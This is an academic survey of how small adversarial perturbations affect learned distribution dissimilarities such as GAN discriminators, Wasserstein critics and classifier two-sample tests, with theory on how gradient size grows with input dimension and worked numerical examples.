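# Adversarial vulnerability of learned distribution dissimilarities and discriminators

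## Measuring the difference between two distributions with a classifier

A distribution dissimilarity is a number that measures how much two probability distributions differ. It need not be a metric, since it may be asymmetric or violate the triangle inequality. Statisticians use dissimilarities to decide whether two sets of measurements come from the same source, and developers of image generators use them to check how closely generated images match real ones. One way to compute a dissimilarity is to train a classifier to distinguish samples of one distribution from samples of the other. High accuracy indicates that the distributions are far apart, while accuracy near chance indicates that they are close or that this particular classifier cannot detect the difference.

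Today the classifier is usually a neural network. Someone can change a neural network's output a great deal by altering its input very slightly, often by too little to see in an image. Researchers have studied this weakness mostly in networks that sort images into categories. When a network is used to measure the difference between two distributions, the same weakness means that the measured difference can change a lot even if the samples hardly change.

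### The best result a classifier can reach

Simon-Gabriel (2020), in *Distribution-Dissimilarities in Machine Learning*, a talk that shares its title with his doctoral thesis, gives the idea a general form. Draw an input X from one of two distributions, P or Q, with equal chance, and let the label Y be +1 if it came from P and −1 if it came from Q. A function φ assigns X a score. A reward R, which is the negative of the loss that training would minimise, rates that score against the label. The classifier-based dissimilarity is the largest expected reward that any function in a chosen class F can reach:

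D(P, Q) = sup over φ in F of E[ R(φ(X), Y) ]

E is the average over draws of X and Y, and "sup" is the maximum, or the value that functions in F approach if none attains it. Different choices of R and F give several standard dissimilarities, up to a constant. In the table, r is the best expected reward.

| Dissimilarity | Reward R | Function class F | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Y · φ(X) | functions with values from −1 to 1 | r |
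| Wasserstein-1 | Y · φ(X) | functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 | 2r |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Y · φ(X) | functions of norm at most 1 in the space that a kernel generates | 2r |
| Jensen-Shannon | ln φ(X) if X is from P, ln(1 − φ(X)) if X is from Q | all functions with values between 0 and 1 | r + ln 2 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input, and Wasserstein-1 limits this constant so that the classifier's score can't change sharply. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) also describes Wasserstein-1 as the minimum total of mass times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. A kernel is a function that rates how similar two inputs are, and MMD compares the average kernel features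 of the two sets. The Jensen-Shannon divergence averages how far P and Q each lie from their midpoint, measured in bits or nats.

The first three rows share a reward and differ only in F. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, had already shown that each dissimilarity of this kind is the negative of the lowest risk open to a classifier restricted to F. They also proved that total variation is the only non-trivial member of both this family and the family to which Jensen-Shannon belongs, the divergences built from the ratio of the two densities. (They define total variation without the factor of one half that comes from drawing P and Q with equal chance, so theirs runs from 0 to 2.)

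Simon-Gabriel warns that too small a class F misses real differences, while too large a class makes the classifier harder to learn and lets the dissimilarity saturate on samples. When it saturates, it jumps to its maximum whatever the underlying distributions are. He gives the example of two nearby inputs, x and y, with P entirely on x and Q entirely on y. A function constrained only to stay between −1 and 1 can take the value 1 at x and −1 at y, so total variation is at its maximum even if a person could not tell x from y. A function with a limited slope cannot drop that far over so short a distance.

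A dissimilarity metrizes weak convergence if it tends to zero exactly when one distribution approaches the other in a sense that counts small shifts of the points as small changes. Wasserstein-1 has this property on bounded spaces, and total variation lacks it. Simon-Gabriel reports that MMD with a continuous kernel on a compact space has the property exactly when MMD is zero only for identical distributions. Unbounded spaces need stronger conditions. He doubts that such guarantees matter much in practice, because they ignore sample size. He points out that image generators trained against an MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which has the guarantee, give worse results than generators trained against a neural network, which lacks it. Practitioners who chose neural networks therefore got better results on ordinary data but gave up known behaviour under small shifts.

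Simon-Gabriel's thesis, *Distribution-Dissimilarities in Machine Learning* (2019), covers both the capacity of F and the fooling of classifiers. In it, he finds that the adversarial vulnerability of neural networks typically grows with the number of input dimensions, whatever the network's topology. He and four co-authors develop this claim in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018).

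### An example with two outcomes

Suppose an input can take only two values, a and b. P gives them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and Q gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The total variation between P and Q is 0.2. The best classifier labels a as P and b as Q, and it is right 60% of the time for inputs from either distribution. In general, when half the inputs come from each distribution, the best accuracy is one half plus half the total variation.

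For Jensen-Shannon, the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence of P from it is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020, and by symmetry Q gives the same, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.020 nats (the unit of information under natural logarithms). A classifier that outputs probabilities instead of labels should output 0.6 for a and 0.4 for b. Its average cross-entropy, the usual training loss for such classifiers, is then 0.673. Always outputting 0.5 gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The best classifier's loss is lower than this by exactly the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

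Neither number depends on the distance between a and b. Wasserstein-1 is 0.2 times that distance, because turning Q into P means moving 0.2 of the probability from b to a. If a and b were two images that differ by a faint tint, Wasserstein-1 would be close to zero, while total variation and Jensen-Shannon would not change.

### From the exact maximum to a trained network

The best function can be found by hand when there are only two outcomes, but not for photographs, because nobody knows the probabilities and the set of all functions is too large to search. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the standard remedy, which is to replace the expectations with averages over small batches of samples and restrict the functions to neural networks. Gradient steps on the network's weights then increase the average reward, and the value they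 reach is used in place of the maximum.

A restricted class of classifiers can underestimate the exact divergence but cannot overestimate it when evaluated on the true distributions. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016), in *f-GAN*, measured this shortfall in a case small enough to compute. They fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units as the classifier. For their Jensen-Shannon objective, the exact value at the best fit was 0.1280, and training reached 0.1226. For the Jeffrey divergence, a symmetric member of the same family, the exact value was 0.5705 and training reached 0.5151, about a tenth lower. The data were one-dimensional, and there is no comparable check for images.

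Finite samples cause an error in the other direction. Two finite sets of photographs have, in practice, no picture in common, so a sufficiently flexible function can give 1 to every member of one set and 0 to every member of the other. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) treats such a discriminator, which is constant on each set and uninformative, as an inevitable result of maximising the objective on samples. The dissimilarity is therefore usable only if the network does not reach the exact maximum. Its value then depends on the architecture, the length of training and the particular samples as well as on P and Q, and an attacker can exploit any part of the learned function that depends more on those other factors than on the distributions.

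Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are the best-known use of a trained classifier of this kind. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator D gives each image a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. With P for real images and Q for generated ones, the objective is

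min over generators, max over D, of E_P[ ln D(x) ] + E_Q[ ln(1 − D(x)) ].

Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of real and generated images. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator's output d at each x maximizes p ln d + q ln(1 − d). The maximum is at d = p/(p + q), which is 0.6 at a and 0.4 at b in the example above. Substituting this back into the objective gives −ln 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between p and q, so a generator that lowers the value of a perfect discriminator makes its images more like real ones by that measure. Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between training the discriminator and the generator, with one step of each in their experiments, because training the discriminator to completion would take too much computation and lead to overfitting.

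*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) introduced a version that trains the discriminator to estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance. This discriminator is called a critic because it outputs any real number instead of classifying. To bound the critic's slope, the method clips every weight to a small interval, from −0.01 to 0.01 in the paper's experiments. The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant depends on the architecture and isn't set directly, so the critic estimates Wasserstein-1 only up to an unknown scale.

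A classifier two-sample test uses the same ingredients to test whether two sets come from the same distribution. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the members of one set 0 and those of the other 1, shuffle them together, and split the result into a training part and a held-out part. They train a classifier on the training part, use its accuracy on the held-out part as the test statistic, and compute how often chance alone would produce an accuracy that high. With 400 held-out inputs and identical distributions, accuracy scatters around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the 60% in the two-outcome example would be four standard deviations above chance. Using held-out inputs removes the saturation problem, because memorising the training samples doesn't raise accuracy on them. Gerber (2025), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, proves that tests based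 on classifier accuracy are close to optimal, which is a strong reason to use them on data that nobody has tampered with.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common metric for image generators. It compares two sets of images using features from a classifier that was pretrained for another purpose. A lower FID means the sets are closer.

### Small changes chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to alter a model's output and kept within a size limit called the budget, ε (epsilon). For images, the budget is usually the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Ordinary image files divide this scale into 255 steps, so a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 steps. Simon-Gabriel defines a model's adversarial damage as the average, over inputs, of the largest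 increase in loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause.

The fast gradient sign method is the simplest way to look for such a perturbation. The attacker computes the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which shows how the output changes with each pixel, and then moves every pixel by the full budget ε in whichever direction pushes the output toward the attacker's goal. For example, if a score's gradient at three pixels is 2, −0.5 and 0.1, an attacker who wants to increase the score raises the first and third pixels by ε and lowers the second by ε. The score goes up by about 2.6ε, the budget times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so even pixels with small gradients contribute to the increase.

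That estimate assumes that the slopes stay the same across the whole step, which may not be true in a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps. After each one, it recomputes the gradient and moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the limit. PGD takes more computation and usually finds a stronger perturbation. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst one, so a model that withstands PGD may still fail against a better search.

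Adversarial training uses attacks on a model to make it more robust. At each training step, the developer perturbs the current batch to make the present model fail, then updates the weights to give the right answers on the perturbed inputs. For a discriminator, the right answers are still "real" and "generated", but a perturbed real photograph is, strictly, no longer a sample of the real distribution. This difficulty does not arise when classifying objects such as cats and trucks.

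GAN training resembles an attack on the discriminator, because the generator and an attacker both follow the discriminator's gradient towards higher scores. However, the generator changes its own weights, which changes all its images at once, and no perturbation budget limits how much its images change between updates.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

An attack on a discriminator may target one input or a whole set. Passing off a single fabricated photograph as real requires changing one score, while making a generator look better than it is requires changing an average over thousands. The two tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If scores lie between 0 and 1, altering one image in a set of 1,000 shifts the average score by at most 0.001, so an attacker has to perturb a good part of the set to change the average much. A critic's output and the logarithmic loss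 of a GAN discriminator have no upper limit, so a few extreme inputs could in principle dominate the average.

The attacker may want to cause either type of error. Making different distributions look alike causes a type II error in a two-sample test, while making samples from the same distribution look different causes a type I error, or false alarm. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the significance level, which the user sets in advance, caps the rate of false alarms. This cap assumes that both samples come from the same distribution, so it no longer applies once someone has perturbed one of them. Whether the alarm is then false is partly a matter of definition, since the perturbed set does differ, if only by changes that no person would notice.

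The measured effect of an attack depends on whether the discriminator is fixed, with its weights unchanged, or retrained on the perturbed samples. In the example with two outcomes, suppose the attacker turns every b from Q into an a. The fixed classifier still answers "P" on seeing a, so it is now wrong about every input from Q, and its overall accuracy falls from 60% to 30%. But Q now puts all its probability on a, which moves it further from P. Total variation doubles to 0.4, the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises from 0.020 to 0.164, and a retrained classifier would reach 70% accuracy. If the attacker instead converted only a third of the b's, Q would be identical to P, and no classifier could do better than chance.

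An attack on a fixed discriminator is thus evidence only about that one function. To defeat a retrained discriminator, the attacker has to bring the distributions close enough that no function in F separates them well, or exploit the training process. A released detector of generated images stays fixed until its next update, and FID uses a pretrained network without refitting it to the images being compared. A classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier on the samples it receives, but an attacker who can alter only the held-out samples still faces a fixed classifier.

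Attackers also differ in what they know. Both gradient methods described above assume full knowledge of the model, including its weights. An attacker with partial knowledge might estimate the gradient by querying the model many times and observing its scores, or might train a substitute network on similar data and hope that perturbations that fool the substitute also fool the target. If the owner will retrain the discriminator, an attacker who knows all its current weights still has only partial knowledge of its future ones. Attackers may also know which defence is in use, and an adaptive attack is one designed with that knowledge. A defence that nobody has tested against adaptive attacks may have performed well only because the attacks were not designed to defeat it.

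## Theory: why small changes to an input move a network's score

The fast gradient sign method works because it matches thousands of tiny input changes to the network's gradient, so their effects on the score add up instead of cancelling. How far they move the score depends on the size of the gradient. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* derives how this size grows with d, the number of input values (three per pixel in a colour image).

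### The dual-norm rule

Let L be the loss on an input and g its gradient, the list of slopes of L with respect to each input value. A small perturbation δ changes L by about g · δ, the sum of each slope times the change in its input value. The attacker wants the δ that maximizes this sum within some limit on the size of δ. If each value can change by at most ε, the best choice is the fast gradient sign step, and the sum is ε times the total of the absolute slopes. If instead the Euclidean length of δ can be at most ε, the best choice is a step of length ε along g, and the sum is ε times the Euclidean length of g.

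The quantity that multiplies ε has a general name. The dual norm of g is the largest value of g · δ over all δ of size at most 1. However one measures the size of a perturbation, therefore,

largest change in L ≈ ε × (dual norm of g).

The ℓp norm of a list of numbers is the p-th root of the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p. Its dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. A cap on the change to each value is a cap on the ℓ∞ norm of the change, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is its own dual.

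The rule uses a linear approximation, so it is exact only for vanishingly small budgets. It also needs a usable gradient. Some defences hide the gradient, but attackers have broken them by approximating it, so a hidden gradient is poor evidence of safety. The derivation does not require L to be a loss. If L is a discriminator's score, the rule gives the largest change in that score.

### One neuron with many inputs

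Consider a score that is a weighted sum of the input values, s = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Standard initialisation draws the weights at random with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that the size of the score does not depend on the number of inputs. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every weight be either 1/√d or −1/√d, with random signs. The gradient of s is the list of weights. An attacker who moves each input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by

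ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d.

With a budget of 1/255 (one brightness step), the score shifts by 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image (d = 3,072) and by 1.52 for a 224×224 one (d = 150,528). If a sigmoid turns the score into a probability and the image starts at 0.5, the attack raises the probability to 0.55 for the small image and 0.82 for the large one. Gaussian weights with the same variance would reduce both shifts by about a fifth.

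A perturbation of the same size with random signs barely moves the score, because its d contributions, each of size ε/√d, mostly cancel. Their sum is typically about ε, or 0.004, at any image size. The attack moves the score 55 times as far as this noise on the small image and 388 times as far on the large one. The unperturbed score does not grow with d either. If all pixel values are near 0.5, its typical size is also 0.5, so changing each pixel of the large image by one brightness step can move the score by three times its usual magnitude.

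The difference between random noise and an attack is larger for a dissimilarity, because it averages scores over many images. Random noise on 1,000 images changes their average score by about 0.0001, because the changes in score also cancel across images. The attack moves every score in the same direction, so the average changes by the full 1.52.

Measuring the budget differently does not help. If each input value moves by ε, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is ε√d and its ℓ1 length is εd. A fair comparison has to scale the budget accordingly, and the product is then the same in every case:

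| Norm that limits the attack | Budget for a change of ε per value | Dual norm of the gradient | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest change) | ε | √d | ε√d |
| ℓ2 (Euclidean) | ε√d | 1 | ε√d |
| ℓ1 (sum of changes) | εd | 1/√d | ε√d |

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had argued in 2015 that vulnerability should grow in proportion to d itself, but they assumed a fixed weight size. In practice, weights shrink as inputs are added. To stop the growth, the weights would have to shrink like 1/d. The typical score on the large image would then fall from 0.5 to about 0.001. In a deep network, the same reduction at every layer would shrink the signal to almost nothing before training could begin.

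### From one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, each input value affects the output through many paths of connections. Most of the units on these paths are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and output zero otherwise, so a path is open only when every ReLU on it receives a positive input. The slope of the output with respect to an input value is the sum, over the open paths, of the product of the weights along each path. Because the initial weights are random with mean zero, the cross terms between different paths average to zero when this sum is squared, leaving only the squared product for each open path.

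The usual initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a variance of 2/k, where k is the number of connections entering the unit. About half of the ReLUs are open, so each connection on a path contributes a factor of 2/k × 1/2 = 1/k. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, 1,000 paths lead from each input value to the output. Each path contributes 1/d × 1/1,000, so the total is 1/d. With 10,000 hidden units, there would be ten times as many paths, each contributing a tenth as much, so the total would still be 1/d.

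The cancellation is general. A random walk backwards from the output chooses one of the k incoming connections with equal probability at every unit. The factor 1/k is the probability of each step, so a path's contribution is the probability of walking it. Every walk ends at an input, so the contributions of all d inputs add up to 1. If the wiring treats all inputs alike, each input contributes 1/d, and each slope has a typical size of 1/√d, as in the single neuron, regardless of the network's width, depth and filter sizes.

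The proof assumes that ReLUs are active half the time regardless of the weights, that weights in different layers are independent, and that the weights entering one unit are uncorrelated. Random initialisation satisfies these conditions at least approximately, but training breaks them. The theorem covers stacks of dense and convolutional layers (apart from small effects at image borders) but not residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

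Average pooling, which replaces a block of a units with their mean, is an exception to the independence from architecture. Its weights are fixed at 1/a, smaller than random weights of size 1/√a, so each pooling layer divides the gradient by √a. If a network shrinks its image to a single pixel per channel using only average pooling, its vulnerability should not depend on dimension. Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories, with 20 networks for each type of layer. Average pooling made the networks more robust than other ways of reducing resolution did, but less than predicted. Training had increased their gradients to about ten times the initial size.

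Later proofs support the rule at initialisation and show where it needs correcting. The root-d result describes the gradient at a typical input, whereas *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) bounds the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. For attacks that cap each value's change, its result, converted to the weight scaling used above, is √d × √(1 + ln H) up to a constant, where H is the number of hidden layers. Depth has little effect, adding a factor of 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred. The result covers only very wide, fully connected networks without bias terms. For a 32×32 colour image and two hidden layers, the required width is about 330,000 units per layer, multiplied by an unspecified constant, which is far more than practical networks have.

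A large shift in the score need not change a decision, so some theorists have asked how far an input must move to flip the sign of the output. For the single neuron, the distance is about 1/√d of the image's Euclidean length, where d is the total number of input values, or 0.26% for a 224×224 image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves a bound of this form for random networks that begin with a convolutional layer. In this theorem, however, d is the number of channels at each position of the input. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing useful for ordinary photographs, which have three colour channels, and is informative only for inputs with many channels. The proof also does not show how to find the perturbation, although earlier work had shown that a single gradient step is enough for fully connected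 random networks.

### Training on perturbed inputs as a penalty on the gradient

The dual-norm rule also explains what adversarial training does when the budget is small. Suppose that each training step averages the loss on an input and the loss on its perturbed copy. The perturbed loss is roughly L + ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the gradient, so the average is

½ [L + (L + ε‖g‖)] = L + (ε/2)‖g‖.

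Training on such pairs is therefore equivalent, to first order, to training on the clean inputs alone with a penalty on the size of the gradient. With Euclidean attacks, the penalty is the one Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, before anyone had described adversarial images. With fast gradient sign attacks, it is on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

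*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* tests this equivalence on CIFAR-10. The experimenters trained copies of one convolutional network with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. They then attacked every network with PGD at a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Gradient penalties and adversarial training gave nearly the same results, including nearly the same trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. A network's average gradient norm almost determined its vulnerability, whichever way it was trained. Penalising the ℓ1 norm also lowered the ℓ2 norm, and vice versa, so protection against one kind of attack extended to the other.

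This is good evidence that gradients account for most of the vulnerability at that budget, which is little more than one brightness step. At 8/255, a budget six times as large, curvature can matter more, and the equivalence may not hold. Even in these experiments, gradients near an image were on average twice as large as at the image itself. The experimenters suggest that this is why training on PGD attacks, which search the area around an image, works better than training on single-step attacks.

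### Whether the dimension effect survives training

To vary d without changing what the images show, the same team enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels. They trained a separate network for each size and each strength of PGD training, keeping the number of weights equal and the structure similar. The test attack was limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of a brightness step.

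After ordinary training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, as at initialisation, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on d. PGD training weakened the growth, and strong enough PGD training removed it, but by then accuracy had started to fall. This happened at a very low strength, about 0.0001 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, or a fortieth of a brightness step.

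Copied pixels add no information, so a network could in principle undo the enlargement by averaging each block. PGD training had roughly that effect, since the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability became the same at every size. The team then assembled about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 categories at 256×256 and made smaller versions by down-sampling. Vulnerability depended on dimension much as before, but PGD training gave better trade-offs on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, because the additional pixels carried information that a robustly trained network could use.

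Gradients also differed sharply between training and test images. On training images, after about 50 passes through the data, the gradient norms fell steadily and stopped depending on the dimension d, even without a defence. On test images, they rose and still grew with dimension like √d. Away from its training data, the network seems to have reverted to the steep gradients it started with. After the test loss reached its minimum, further training improved test accuracy but also increased vulnerability, so stopping early acted as a mild defence.

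### Applying the result to discriminators

The path argument concerns one output at a time, so it applies directly to a newly initialised discriminator or critic made of dense and convolutional ReLU layers. The evidence about trained networks comes entirely from classifiers that sort photographs into fixed categories. None of these experiments trained a network to separate two sets of samples or to compete against a changing generator, and the theory does not establish how such training affects the gradient.

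Classifiers had steeper gradients on test inputs than on training inputs. A classifier two-sample test scores held-out inputs, and a GAN discriminator scores images the generator has just produced, which is a reason to expect both to be vulnerable. A GAN discriminator usually gets only a few updates between changes to the generator, which might limit its vulnerability as early stopping does, but this is a conjecture.

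The effect of a shift in the score also depends on the starting score. A shift of 1.52 raises a sigmoid discriminator's output from 0.5 to 0.82, but lowers an output of 0.99 only to 0.96. The flat end of the sigmoid therefore partly protects a confident discriminator, but GAN training aims to bring the output to 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest. A critic has no sigmoid and so lacks this protection. The single neuron above has a gradient of Euclidean length exactly 1, so it satisfies the slope limit in the definition of Wasserstein-1, yet its score still moves by 1.52. Whether that shift is large depends on the gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated images.

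### Explanations that blame the data

Rival theorems explain the vulnerability by the geometry of high-dimensional data instead of by flaws in the network. They imply that every classifier must be vulnerable, however it is trained. The proofs rest on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region holds half of the probability, almost all of the rest lies close to that region's boundary. A classifier divides the space into regions, so most inputs lie near a boundary.

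Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in 2019 for images as points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. An image from a given class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance r, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πr²) / (2πr).

U is the highest value of the class's probability density, and the classifier must assign the class less than half of the cube's volume. An average change of one brightness step per value corresponds to r = 0.22 for a 32×32 colour image and 1.52 for a 224×224 one, which match the score shifts above. If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and the theorem would guarantee that an attack of this size succeeds on at least 37% of the small images and 99.99% of the large ones. With only two classes, at most one can occupy less than half of the cube, so for a discriminator the guarantee can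 cover real images or generated ones, but not both.

Photographs are unevenly distributed in the cube. Neighbouring pixels are correlated, more strongly at higher resolution, so Simon-Gabriel and his co-authors argued that extra pixels should make robust classification easier and that the classifiers are at fault. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the volume that image classes occupy. For each class they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the main directions of variation, and wrote its volume as e^(−λd). If volumes shrank at a fixed rate per dimension, λ would stay constant. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96. Such small volumes make U so large that the theorem's lower bound on the probability falls below zero and guarantees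 nothing. The measurement needed at least 30,000 images per class, most of them rotated, cropped or filtered copies, so the exact values are rough. But at realistic perturbation sizes the theorem would need λ to be below about 0.0003, and no plausible error in the boxes could account for so large a difference.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the assumption that images are evenly spread with the assumption that a smooth generator produces them from a list of m independent Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector. If the generator's output changes by at most K per unit of change in the latent vector, and no class holds more than half of the images, then a perturbation of Euclidean length 2K can change any classifier's answer on more than 80% of the images. After normalisation, a typical image has a length of about √m, so for a given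 K the relative size of the perturbation depends on the number of latent values, not the number of pixels. With K = 1 and m = 100, the perturbation is a fifth of the image's length.

They compared this limit with real classifiers, using a GAN with 100 latent values as the generator. On CIFAR-10, the limit implies that a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length will fool any classifier for a quarter of the images. The measured perturbation was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the networks were 500 and 50 times as fragile as the geometry of the data requires. Even if the limit is correct, it explains very little of the observed vulnerability.

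A discriminator fits the theorem's assumption unusually well, because half of its inputs do come from a smooth generator. But the guarantee is strong only when the discriminator can hardly tell the two distributions apart. If it labels half of the generated images as real, moving the latent vector by a distance of 1 can change the label for at least 68% of all generated images. If it correctly labels 99% of them as generated, the theorem guarantees this for only 9%. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that two classifiers that agree on nearly all images share most of their adversarial perturbations, which would help an attacker who has to work with a substitute network.

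### Two later tests

If networks are vulnerable because they behave like weighted sums, an attacker who controls only some of the input values should lose strength at a predictable rate. An attacker who controls a tenth of the values can move the single neuron's score only a tenth as far, and so needs ten times the budget per value to compensate. Under a Euclidean budget, the attacker needs only √10, or about 3.2, times as much. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) by confining PGD to randomly chosen parts of the input. They attacked networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (using 10,000 validation images for ImageNet). After they rescaled the budget by the predicted factor, the curves of attack success against budget nearly coincided, whatever fraction of the input the attacker controlled.

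Godfrey and colleagues predicted from Shafahi's analysis that success should not depend on that fraction under either kind of budget. They stop short of saying their results refute the analysis, because its inequalities might be loose. Their experiments support the view that networks are locally close to linear, but do not test how the weights scale with image size, because each network kept its full input throughout.

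Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues varied image size on newer architectures. They trained 192 networks on three sets of photographs and generated images, prepared at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge. Some networks were defended by adversarial training, and others by JPEG compression or denoising of the inputs. The distortion within which 90% of attacks on a network succeeded generally fell as resolution rose, including in defended networks. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed photographs, the average change per value dropped from 4.0 brightness steps at 64 pixels per edge to 1.7 at 400.

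That is a reduction by a factor of 2.4. If the gap between the scores of competing classes stayed the same, the root-d rule would predict a factor of 6.25, the ratio of the edge lengths. The rule seems to get the direction right but overstate the rate for this network, perhaps because the gap widens when the input contains more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the architecture or the geometry of the data causes the trend. Their volume measurements are evidence against the existing geometric proofs, but they do not rule out a better one.

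## Theory: how a discriminator's task differs from image classification

The explanations above all treat it as a fault when a small change to an input greatly changes the output. That is fair for an image classifier, because a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after slight changes to its pixels. But some of a discriminator's sensitivity may be correct, because two distributions may differ only by slight changes to their samples, and a discriminator that ignored such changes could not tell them apart.

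### When sensitivity is correct

Suppose that P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and that Q has the same standard deviation but mean m. The logarithm of the density ratio is

ln [p(x)/q(x)] = −(m/s²) × (x − m/2).

An ideal GAN discriminator that compares distributions P and Q, with densities p and q, outputs p/(p + q), which is the sigmoid of log(p/q). If P and Q are Gaussians with means 0 and m and the same standard deviation s, this log ratio has a slope of size m/s² everywhere and changes sign at m/2. A sample at the centre of Q is therefore only m/2 from the boundary between the two answers.

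With m = 0.02 and s = 0.01, the slope is 200. Shifting an input from 0.02 to 0.01 (between two and three brightness steps, if the input is a pixel) moves the log ratio by 2, and the probability that the input came from P rises from 0.12 to 0.50. Q produces values near 0.02 about seven times as often as P does, and the two produce values near 0.01 equally often, so both probabilities are correct and a score that moved less would be a worse estimate.

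The same can happen across a whole image. Let P consist of 224×224 colour images of pure noise, in which each value varies independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let Q be the same noise, one brightness step brighter. The ideal discriminator adds up all the values and compares the total with a threshold, and it makes fewer than one error in a trillion images. Yet an attacker can bring a typical image from Q to the threshold by darkening half of its values by one step, and darkening all of them turns Q into P exactly. On 32×32 images, the ideal discriminator is right only 86% of the time, but the change per pixel needed to reach the threshold is the same. The data in this example require a steep score, because a fixed change per pixel moves the log ratio in proportion to the number of input values, faster than the root-d growth of a randomly initialised network.

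Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derive the best accuracy that any classifier of two distributions can reach under attack. An attacker with budget ε can make two inputs identical if they lie at most 2ε apart, by moving each halfway towards the other. The best accuracy therefore depends on c, the smallest possible share of pairs that lie more than 2ε apart when samples of P are paired with samples of Q. If the two distributions are equally frequent, the best accuracy is (1 + c)/2. At ε = 0, c is the total variation distance between P and Q. For the two normal distributions above, the best accuracy is 84% without an attack, 69% at a budget of 0.005 and 50% at 0.01, regardless of architecture or training method.

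Accuracy under attack is also limited in image classification. Pydi and Jog computed the limit for CIFAR-10 and three other image sets, and found that perfect accuracy under attack was impossible even on the training images. But images of different objects, such as a cat and a truck, usually differ by far more than an invisible perturbation. Real and generated images may not differ by that much, and a GAN's training is meant to make them more alike.

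### Robustness and the size of the difference

An older bound ties robustness directly to the dissimilarity that a classifier measures. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define a classifier's robustness ρ as the average Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. The argument is short for a linear score f(x) = w · x + b, for which that distance is |f(x)| divided by the length of w. With the label Y again +1 for P and −1 for Q, |f| equals Y · f on a correctly labelled input and is larger than Y · f by 2|f| on a wrongly labelled one. Averaging over two equally frequent classes gives

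ρ ≤ (1/‖w‖) × { ½ [E_P f − E_Q f] + 2 × (largest |f|) × (error rate) }.

The first term in the braces is the expected reward that defines total variation, Wasserstein-1 and MMD. If a linear classifier makes few errors, its robustness is therefore limited by the difference it detects between P and Q. When b = 0, the bound simplifies to half the distance between the means of P and Q, plus 2M times the error rate, where M is the maximum input length, which the theorem assumes is finite. For the large noise images, with the far tails cut off and the values centred, the bound is about 0.76, less than 0.4% of an uncentred image's length.

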